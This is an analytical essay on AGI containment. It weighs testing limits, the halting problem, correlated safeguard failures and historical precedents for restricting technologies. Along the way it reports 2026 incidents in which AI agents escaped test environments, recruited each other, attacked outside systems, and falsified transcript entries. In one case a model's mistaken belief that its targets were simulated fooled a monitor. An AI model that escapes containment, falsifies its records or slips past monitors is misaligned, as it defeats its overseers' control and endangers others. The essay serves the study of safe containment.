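METR's investigation at OpenAI explained a great deal about why the agents behaved as they did, but it gave no verdict on containment because the agreed questions excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would be enough. Two people from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days there, and OpenAI chose the dates they could examine. METR stood by its conclusions but disclosed that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. One reader of *Brief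 independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the forum version of the report, wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that US crash investigators have, by law if necessary. Anyone judging containment would need at least that much, because the builder has the most to gain from a narrow set of questions.

### Failure rates that other industries accept

Aircraft makers work to some of the strictest limits on failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, gives the usual requirement for life-critical systems as a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. Tegmark cites a limit for nuclear reactors of a one-in-a-million chance of meltdown per year, which looks looser, but a year is much longer than a flight.

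In 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic explosion might set off a fusion reaction in the atmosphere and destroy life on Earth. This is a closer precedent than a plane crash or a meltdown, neither of which would kill everyone. According to dev.ua, the physicist Arthur Compton recalled in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculations put the odds at slightly less than one in three million. He is also often quoted as saying that he would have stopped the project if the odds were above about three in a million. These figures differ by a factor of nine, so neither is reliable as an exact standard, but both are thousands of times lower than the 1% limit in the earlier invented example.

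Tegmark wants AI companies to make the same sort of calculation. With three of his students at MIT, he defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. He estimated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat, according to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a 2025 news report. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he told journalists it is not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hopes that if several companies calculated the figure, they would create political pressure for safety standards.

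I would not put much weight on the 90% itself.

The physicists of 1945 were studying a single reaction and could base their calculation on measured properties of the atoms in air. An estimate for AI has to cover systems that nobody has designed yet and that may work against their containment. The comparison with Compton is more useful for deciding what to require of builders. He insisted on a numerical estimate before the test went ahead, and no AI company has offered one that outsiders could check in the same way.

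Any such number also needs a unit, such as risk per run or total risk over many runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the one test that led to the Hugging Face attack. If one run in a million ended in an escape, a company making 30,000 runs a day would expect an escape about once a month. To keep the total risk below 1% over a billion runs, the risk per run would have to be below one in a hundred billion.

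Most escapes would not be catastrophes, as the 2026 cases show, so the tolerable rate of escapes could be higher than that of irreversible losses. If one escape in a thousand caused an irreversible loss, a builder could allow a thousand escapes for every such loss it would tolerate. But nobody knows the proportion, and it presumably rises as models become more capable, so a cautious judge would count every escape as a failure.

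### What testing can establish

Suppose a system stays contained in all n independent trials. If the true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes about three million such trials, and the strictest aviation limit would take three billion flights. A single failure increases the number required.

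Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to show by testing that aircraft software is reliable enough. If a system may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Fixing faults as they appear does not help enough. In one experiment, removing six bugs cut a program's failure rate to below one in a thousand inputs, but they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 to reach the aviation standard. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take about 340,000 years.

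In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar view of critical software in general. They wrote that a rigorous demonstration is necessary whenever there is a numerical requirement, but that the makers of the most critical software usually don't provide such a demonstration. In 2011, they explained that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper.

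AI has one advantage over aircraft here because it can be copied cheaply. If each trial lasted ten hours, a company running 10,000 agents at a time could finish three million trials in about four months. Large AI companies could probably afford that. The harder problem is whether those trials would provide as much evidence as three million independent ones.

Containment trials are not independent evidence if they affect each other. OpenAI meant its 1,200 agents to work separately, but once they began sharing discoveries and recruiting one another, their runs were closer to one large trial than to 1,200 small ones. Even agents that never communicate are copies of the same model and share its weaknesses, so an unusual situation that leads one to break out may lead thousands to do the same.

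The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system, because measured failure rates can vary widely with the conditions. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Dividing all seven known runs by the 481 million transcripts in its later search gives about one in 69 million. In the British tests, which deliberately switched on the internet and used a somewhat broader definition of misconduct, the rate was about one in five. Each rate describes a different mixture of models, tasks and opportunities, so none can be treated as the general failure rate.

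A new model changes the conditions again. Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure, and noted that testing would be even less practical if the chance changed over time. A model's abilities change with each round of training, and Anthropic lists possible sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its August argument. A clean record for last year's model is some evidence about this year's, but the 3/n formula does not measure how strong that evidence is.

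A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. The usual worry is that it will behave well in tests and badly afterwards, in which case it could pass any number of trials without being safe outside them. Mythos 5 had the reverse problem, since it attacked real systems while insisting that they were simulated. When Anthropic recreated the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how they would behave in the real world.

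Containment is easier to test than alignment in one respect. A tester can instruct the model to try to escape, so it matters less whether the model knows it is being tested. The result is still misleading if the model holds back. The tester also needs reliable records, and METR found that about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined contained entries the agents had falsified. These falsifications were small experiments that were easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. It had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

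### What the halting problem rules out

If testing cannot reach the required rate, a builder might hope to prove that a system is safe. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no general method of proof can exist. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker program can answer this correctly for every program and input. If one existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

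The step from halting to harm is short:

1. Suppose that there is a checker that always gives a correct answer about whether any program, on any input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T stops. It is therefore harmful if T halts on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
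4. The harm checker's answer about the new program would thus reveal whether T halts. Since no program can do that for every T, there can be no such harm checker.

The proof is sound, but the paper's title overstates it. The proof rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but leaves open one that correctly approves some programs and refuses all others. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, which is acceptable if the builder can write a useful program that passes. Aguirre hopes for a provable off switch of this type.

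Turing's result also concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with N bits of memory has at most 2^N possible states, so without outside input it must either stop or repeat a state within 2^N steps. In principle, someone could find out which by waiting. Waiting is impractical, since even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, but this means the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation rather than logical impossibility.

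Containing a program does not require predicting everything it will do. A program on a computer that isn't connected to anything cannot send a message over the internet, whatever it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a superintelligence that could run any program on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that strict containment would require simulating that superintelligence. A builder could instead restrict what the system receives and what it can affect.

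Such a proof can establish a precise claim like "no data leaves through this connection", but "no one comes to harm" is too vague to prove. It also covers only the system it describes. If Anthropic's partner had proved that its test environment was sealed, the proof would no longer have applied once someone configured the real environment differently.

### What a stronger design would need

The environments that failed in 2026 were built for routine tests, not to hold AGI. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, which is plausible because the models found a connection that should not have existed. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its agents overcame restrictions that were in place, and did so again after the company had repaired them. We cannot tell from either case whether a much stricter design would hold.

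One common approach is to add more safeguards, so that a model that gets past one meets another. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand attempts, and fail independently, both will fail once in a million attempts. But if one in ten of the attempts that defeat the first also defeats the second, the combined rate is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with backup software. Engineers hoped that separately written versions would fail independently, but could not show this by experiment at the reliability they needed.

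Anthropic, for example, recently tested whether its monitors would have caught its incidents. Its new live monitors reliably did. Another set, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the targets were simulated. The same mistake would have caused both the model's own restraint and the monitor to fail, so a safety case that multiplied their failure rates as if they were independent would have far underestimated the risk.

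A builder could go further by keeping AGI on machines with no network connection and inspecting all data leaving the building. That would remove the most obvious routes that the 2026 models took to outside systems, but also much of the reason for building AGI, since a system that cannot act on the world directly can help only by giving people answers. The system could still affect the outside world through those answers, because people may run code it has written or follow advice whose consequences they do not understand. The builder would then have to show that the people reading the answers could catch a harmful one, which is harder to test than a network connection and becomes harder as the system becomes more intelligent than its readers.

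## Dangerous technologies that states gave up, delayed or kept for themselves

According to the exclusion argument, a state should not build AGI, at least for now. Governments have occasionally decided the same about other technologies. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because nobody could be sure of controlling their effects. In 1976 its main funder of medical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), refused to pay for some genetic experiments and allowed others only in laboratories that could contain them. But when Congress considered the dangers of nuclear energy in 1946, it concluded that the government should have almost exclusive ownership of the technology.

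### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on November 25, 1969, without waiting for any other country to do the same. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he wrote that the weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". He feared they would cause global epidemics and harm future generations. This reasoning is close to the first step of the exclusion argument. But Nixon set no condition for starting again, so he was giving the weapons up for good.

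The same review covered chemical weapons, which Nixon kept, promising only that the United States would never use them first. The fact that germs multiply and nerve gas does not may not explain why he treated the two differently. Most of the biological agents in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not pass easily from person to person, so a global epidemic was not the most likely result of using them.

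Biological weapons' limited military usefulness probably mattered at least as much. Biological agents take days to work and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Some advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from a successful American programme how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Secretary of Defense himself had asked for the review, according to a list of declassified papers in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon assured the public that limiting the programme to defensive research would not leave the country open to surprise. He cited uncontrollable consequences, but his decision is a weaker precedent than his words suggest because he was giving up weapons that his country could easily do without.

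Even President Nixon's simple renunciation of biological weapons left its scope unclear. Within weeks, newspapers reported that officials disagreed about whether it covered toxins, which are poisons that living things make but which do not reproduce. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the United States could keep them. Nixon settled the matter in February 1970 by renouncing them too. The disputed line between AGI and superintelligence could cause similar trouble, with much more at stake.

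The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned the American decision into a treaty. Its members agree never to "develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain" biological weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The ban covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to fill bombs. The treaty is a full renunciation because each member must both give up the weapons itself and prevent anyone on its territory from making them.

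The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The treaty also does not ban research. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the original British draft would have banned it, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed that provision.

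The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it. Leitenberg, a specialist in the history of biological weapons, writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready for a major war and could have started producing biological agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order.

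After the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain, the American and British governments confronted Moscow about its biological weapons programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for at least the treaty's first 15 years. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three military laboratories at the centre of the programme were still closed to outsiders.

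Soviet leaders did the opposite of what Nixon did, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this partly to scientists. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and biologists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country's institutes. This explanation relies heavily on former employees' accounts because the official records are still secret. It is plausible, though, and anyone designing a ban on AGI should expect some researchers to lobby for exceptions on defence grounds.

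Soviet leaders also had some reason to doubt that the Americans had stopped. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the United States used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision, but no inspector could have shown Soviet leaders that the claim was false.

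The breach did the United States little military harm. Leitenberg found that Soviet bombers carrying biological weapons could not have reached the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and that their likely targets were in Europe and China. The United States could withstand the cheating because it had other ways to defend itself. A country that gave up AGI while a rival secretly built it might have no such protection. If the rival's system also escaped, the country that had kept its promise would suffer along with everyone else.

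Members of the convention are still negotiating about verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after an August meeting they had five days of negotiation left to finish recommendations on verification and six other subjects before a review conference in 2027. On December 7, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them that the convention provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

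### Recombinant DNA

While the Soviet military was taking up genetic engineering, the scientists who had invented it were pausing parts of their work. Recombinant DNA technology joins DNA from different organisms and inserts it into a living cell, often a bacterium, which copies it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The usual host was *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and Berg's group feared that altered bacteria might infect laboratory workers and spread. No one had been hurt and the request had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it.

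The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), they recommended that experiments go ahead under containment standards matched to their "perceived hypothetical risk". The NIH issued detailed guidelines based on this idea in June 1976. These were stricter than the Asilomar proposals, according to a government notice about them, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Later that year Singer, a biochemist at the National Cancer Institute, described the guidelines as the product of a year and a half of intensive work.

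The guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare illustrated for the public. A P1 laboratory needed only standard equipment. P2 added some precautions against airborne droplets, and P3 required controlled access and inward airflow. P4 was for potentially harmful or epidemic pathogens, and its staff might work in full-body suits.

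Biological containment meant using a bacterium that would die if it got out. It had three levels for K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used:

- EK1 was ordinary K-12, which already survives poorly in the human gut.
- EK2 was a version with genetic defects so severe that no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under natural conditions.
- EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness other scientists had independently confirmed in animals and in other realistic environments.

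A stronger physical barrier could partly make up for a weaker biological one, and vice versa. To clone random pieces of monkey DNA, for example, a researcher needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain. The rules for primates were especially strict because their DNA was more likely to contain viruses that could infect people. Some experiments had to wait until the microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a bacterium weak enough to qualify as EK2.

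EK3 is a close precedent for demonstrated containment because it required a stated limit on the failure rate and independently checked evidence. The limit was also easy to test, at least in the laboratory. If none of about 300 million cells survived, the 3/n rule would support a failure rate below one in 100 million, and a millilitre of dense culture holds around a billion cells. AI companies would find it far harder to run 300 million realistic escape attempts, and an AI, unlike the bacteria, might recognise that it was being tested.

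The NIH prohibited some experiments at every level of containment. Researchers could not clone DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, make bacteria that produce potent toxins such as botulinum, or spread drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally, if that could make a treatment useless. An NIH notice explains that the guidelines relied on containment and so also prohibited the deliberate release of altered organisms. American history has no closer example of a class of civilian research that the state refused to fund because it was too dangerous.

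The rules became looser as evidence came in. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic disease. NIH scientists then tested one of the original fears. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They did this in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, formerly the centre of the American biological weapons programme. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its requirements in stages from 1979. By 1982 most work with K-12 needed only ordinary precautions, and case-by-case review had replaced the outright prohibitions.

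Some of those reviews are still required. Experiments that deliberately transfer drug resistance, which Berg's group worried about in 1974, need approval from both the NIH and a local safety committee before they begin, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

### Rules that bound only public money

The guidelines of 1976 were a condition of NIH funding. Companies that used their own money could ignore them, and at first scientists whose grants came from elsewhere could too. Today the guidelines cover every institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research. In the late 1970s, Congress considered bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Some companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and a few local governments made them compulsory. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did so in 1977.

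The American government restricted the recombinant DNA research it paid for and left most private research alone. The same would happen if a state accepted the exclusion argument and did nothing more. This affected the race to produce human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its experiment to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, because the American rules for human DNA were so strict. The new company Genentech and its partners produced the insulin first. They used private money and a gene made from chemicals, which would have fallen outside the strictest rules even with public funding.

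Nobody was harmed as a result, because the danger turned out to be small. If it had been serious, the rules would have held back the more closely supervised laboratories and given the less supervised ones an advantage. An AGI policy that applied only to the state could do the same.

### Nuclear energy

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all the country's fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The commission also owned nearly all the plants that could produce this material. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not own the material or make it for themselves.

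The US government gave up the civilian part of its nuclear monopoly within two decades. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. The government kept its monopoly on weapons.

It made sense to ask who should own nuclear bombs because people knew how to store them securely. A bomb cannot copy itself or leave storage on its own, so the main danger was that somebody would choose to use it. A public monopoly addressed that danger, at least in the view of people who trusted their own government more than private owners or foreign powers.

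Other American officials thought no national government should have that power. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. It proposed to take away "from individual nations or their citizens the legal right" to carry out intrinsically dangerous nuclear activities and to assign those activities to an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material, while nations and companies remained free to do safer work.

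The plan's argument about inspection is still useful. If every country may run a plant that makes nuclear fuel, provided that it diverts none to bombs, inspectors have to watch every plant and guess at each government's intentions, while rival governments have good reason to prepare in secret. If no country may run such a plant, inspectors only have to find one, because its existence is a violation whatever its owner says it is for. Acheson's committee thought that a bare promise to outlaw atomic weapons would offer "little hope". The Biological Weapons Convention later relied on just that sort of promise, and its purpose test gives inspectors the harder job of judging intentions.

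Some people also hoped for a technical solution, in which producers could "denature" fuel by mixing in material that made it unsuitable for bombs. According to the State Department's April 1946 press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, gathered some of its scientists to study denaturing after public confusion about it. They supported the idea but concluded that controls based on denaturing alone would not be safe enough.

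The United States took a revised version of the plan to the United Nations later in 1946. The Soviet Union blocked it and tested its own bomb in 1949. Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted to exclude every state, including their own, from the dangerous work, but only if the others agreed. The plan's failure left the Atomic Energy Act in force by default.

### Mirror life

Many scientists want nobody to build mirror life, which does not yet exist. Most of the large molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might miss it because they recognise invaders largely by their shape, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants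 with little to stop it.

Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to work towards mirror bacteria in December 2024 and backed the call with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create the bacteria, even with built-in containment, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is stricter than the rule for recombinant DNA. The scientists at Asilomar thought a weakened bacterium in a good laboratory would be safe enough, but the 38 did not trust containment for something that might be unstoppable after a single failure. Several of them had worked towards mirror life. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that they believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

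There is still time to act on mirror life. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* cites scientists who think it is more than ten years away and would take a great deal of money to develop. But according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make it "is growing", because laboratories have built several of the necessary parts, including mirror enzymes.

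International bodies have mostly tried to treat mirror organisms differently from the useful molecules they contain. Mirror molecules last longer in the body and could make good drugs, and chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) describes the World Health Organization's position of February 2026 as continuing to study such molecules but drawing red lines around organisms that can reproduce. It also reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells and that two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have ruled out funding such work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation.

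The United States has gone further in the research it funds. A 2026 White House policy bars federal funding for seven kinds of biological research, including work on mirror life, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government would need a new law from Congress to control privately funded work, and as of September, when the article appeared, no country had banned mirror life by law. Scientists disagree about whether a ban would be premature. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter regulation find the policy's wording too vague.

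For now, the American government will not fund mirror life but has not stopped anyone else from funding it. The state would treat AGI the same way under the exclusion argument.

### What put a technology in the category

The cases differ in how useful the technology was to an army, how easily states could check on each other, whether the technology had a substitute, and whether the hazard could spread without human help.

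| Technology | Military value | Checking on others | Substitutes | Does it spread by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Low for a nuclear power | Hard, because civilian laboratories use the same equipment | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Some agents do |
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain in 1975 | Hard, because a small laboratory is enough | Few, but the delay was short | Possibly, if the host survived |
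| Nuclear energy | Very high for bombs | Easier, because it needs uranium and large plants | None for bombs | No |
| Mirror bacteria | Low, because they would threaten their maker | Hard | Mirror molecules made by chemistry | Probably |
| AGI | Possibly very high | Large training runs are visible, but copies are easy to hide | Narrower AI, for some uses | Yes, if it can copy itself to other computers |

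Military value explains the decisions best. No state in these cases gave up a technology that it believed would decide a war. Ease of checking seems to have mattered less at the start, since Nixon acted alone and could not reliably check on the Soviet Union. It mattered a great deal afterwards, when the Soviet programme escaped exposure for so long. New methods could eventually make checking easier for mirror life. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports that scientists may now be able to detect it.

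States have good reason to avoid a hazard that spreads by itself, but the Soviet Union made weapons from smallpox, which is highly contagious. Most countries have given up chemical weapons, even though they do not reproduce, under a 1993 treaty that provides for inspections. The section's four main cases are too few to separate these influences with any confidence, especially as the United States made most of the decisions.

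"A technology the state should not build" is therefore a real category, but states have put a technology in it only when they believed they could manage without it, however dangerous it was. A supporter of the exclusion argument can reply that AGI nobody can contain has no military value, because an army can't rely on a weapon it does not control. This is a good reply if the lack of control is obvious, but it is less likely to persuade a general who thinks there is a 90% chance that the system will obey.

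### Where AGI fits

Like biological weapons, AGI might have effects far beyond the country that released it. But the treaty's purpose test would be little use for AGI. It makes sense to ask what an anthrax culture is for, because anthrax in a vaccine laboratory is much less dangerous than anthrax in a bomb. An AGI system that slipped out of control while looking for cancer drugs, however, could be just as dangerous as one that did so while planning a war. A ban would therefore have to cover building AGI for any purpose, as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan did for uranium plants.

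Recombinant DNA is the closest parallel to the exclusion argument, because the NIH made permission depend on containment and relaxed its rules when the evidence improved. The scientists could also start with a weakened organism, the bacterium E. coli K-12. An AI developer might similarly make a model that runs only on special hardware. But K-12 did not become better at surviving as scientists learned more about it, while each new AI model may be better than the last at escaping. A pause in the 1970s also delayed research by only a few months and cost little money. The companies now trying to build AGI are worth trillions of dollars and would fight a delay much harder than the scientists at Asilomar did.

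Nuclear energy is the best comparison for AGI's strategic importance, and partly for verification. Training the largest models takes vast numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant, so plans for an international halt set limits on computing power. But a thief can copy a finished model onto a set of drives and leave the original in place, which is impossible with uranium.

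The difference in containment matters more than either of these. The lawmakers of 1946 could give nuclear material to a public body because that body could keep it locked up. A state or an international authority that took over AGI would reduce the rivalry between builders, which might give it more time to be careful. But it would still need a way to keep the system inside the laboratory, and neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would provide one.

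## The objection that containment does not depend on governance

If a ministry took over OpenAI tomorrow, it would inherit the same models, servers and weak points in the test environments. Based on this intuition, defenders of the independence objection can say that an argument against the state in particular must contain a mistake.

The objection can mean three things. The logical claim is that containment is a property of the system, not of its owner. The causal claim is that a system is equally likely to be contained under public or private ownership. The normative claim is that if building an uncontained system is wrong, it is wrong for everyone, including the state. Writers usually assert one of these in passing, so the full objection, like the exclusion argument, is partly a reconstruction.

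The logical claim is most plausible when only the owner changes. If the Treasury acquired half of OpenAI overnight, a model that had no route to the internet before the acquisition would still have none afterwards. But containment means keeping a system within limits its operators have set, and a new owner may set different ones. A model that emails strangers, for example, is contained only if its operators allow email. The claim is therefore plausible only for a fixed set of limits.

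Even then, it does not follow that governance has no effect on containment. Whether a bridge is standing is a fact about the bridge, but more bridges will fall if a city stops inspecting them.

The equation can also mislead anyone who only compares public laboratories with private ones. In a hypothetical case, the state takes over only laboratories that are in trouble, and each takeover raises the chance of containment from 70% to 80%. If the laboratories that stay private have a 90% chance, the public ones will look worse even though public ownership helped. The causal claim should compare the same laboratory under public and private ownership, but nobody can directly observe both.

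The normative claim could be true even if the causal claim were false. Its premise is that building an uncontained system is wrong because it endangers other people. That danger is the same whoever funds the work.

### Four possible cases

A laboratory can be public or private, and its system can be contained or uncontained.

| | Public laboratory | Private laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Contained** | The system stays within its limits, and the state holds whatever power it brings | The system stays within its limits, and a company holds that power |
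| **Uncontained** | Everyone is at risk, and taxpayers paid for it | Everyone is at risk, and investors paid for it |

The logical claim is that a public or a private laboratory could conceivably have either a contained or an uncontained system, so knowing who owns a laboratory does not settle whether its system is contained. If Aguirre is right that nobody could control superintelligence, neither a public nor a private laboratory could contain it.

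The causal claim is that public and private AGI systems are equally likely to be contained. If 90% of private systems would be contained, so would 90% of public ones. The claim is trivially true if containment is impossible, since both chances are then zero. Someone who believes containment is impossible therefore has no reason to prefer either owner on grounds of containment.

Under the normative claim, building uncontained AGI is wrong for both a government and a company, or for neither. The claim is no reason to object to either of them building contained AGI, although people may still object to either one holding that much power.

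By itself, the exclusion argument applies only to uncontained public laboratories. The normative claim exposes this gap, but closing it does not give the state permission to build. If building uncontained AGI is wrong for everyone, it is wrong for the state, as the exclusion argument holds, and for OpenAI too. An official could argue in reverse that the state may do whatever companies may do, but this would justify building uncontained AGI only if companies were entitled to build it, and the normative claim gives no reason to think they are.

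### Why the objection also counts against nationalisation

If ownership has no effect on containment, a state cannot make AGI safer by buying it. Anyone who uses the objection to defend a government project therefore has to give up one of the main reasons for the project.

The forum post *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that "a misaligned military AGI is no safer than a misaligned corporate one". It criticises many pause proposals, including the 2023 open letter that asked for six months, for targeting private laboratories and leaving out state programmes, which is the opposite gap to the one in the exclusion argument. However, the post does not accept the causal claim, because it also warns that classified state programmes are notoriously hard to oversee. It proposes that every developer publish its alignment methods, on the theory that a technique that works for one owner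 will work for another. It acknowledges that some of these techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them would have a drawback.

Supporters of nationalisation often deny that containment and governance are separate questions. *The Left Should Start Taking AI Capabilities Seriously*, a 2026 essay aimed at left-wing organisers, holds that misaligned AI is "likely not a fact of the technology itself" but a product of the race between companies. It suggests either giving officials stationed in the laboratories the power to stop dangerous work, much as the government supervises weapons contractors, or confining frontier development to one public laboratory. It also argues that some form of nationalisation would let the United States negotiate a credible slowdown with China. But its introductory note concedes that misalignment might be a plain technical failure and that a misaligned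 AI under democratic government would still be "quite bad".

That concession is correct, and the author can make it without giving up the proposal. Nationalisation could still help if racing makes companies careless and a public laboratory would race less. This causal argument needs evidence about how public laboratories behave.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar argument from the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. The founders started these companies because they feared what a company like Google might do with AI, and market incentives then changed both companies. Schneier and Sanders argue that under public ownership, models could be "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits". This argument is mostly about the models' purpose. A national laboratory with admirable goals could still connect a test environment to the internet by mistake.

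### The socialist case against nationalising AI

Socialists disagreed about the Sanders plan in the summer of 2026, and one of their arguments resembles the independence objection. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* rejects the view that AI is a neutral technology whose benefits merely need sharing out. It calls AI "a weapon of class war from above" and says employers want it because it can replace skilled workers' knowledge with something cheaper. It concludes that nationalising AI "does nothing to change that". In this view, the harm comes with the technology, so changing the owner would not remove it.

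This breaks with a long socialist tradition. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* says socialist thought has usually treated machines as neutral instruments that are harmful only because the wrong class directs them.

The comparison with containment is imperfect, though. Employers want cheaper labour, so a public owner with other aims could at least try to develop a different kind of AI. By contrast, hardly any owner wants an AGI system to escape. Replacing a greedy owner with a public-spirited one would remove a motive for cutting corners, but the engineers would still have to work out how to contain the system.

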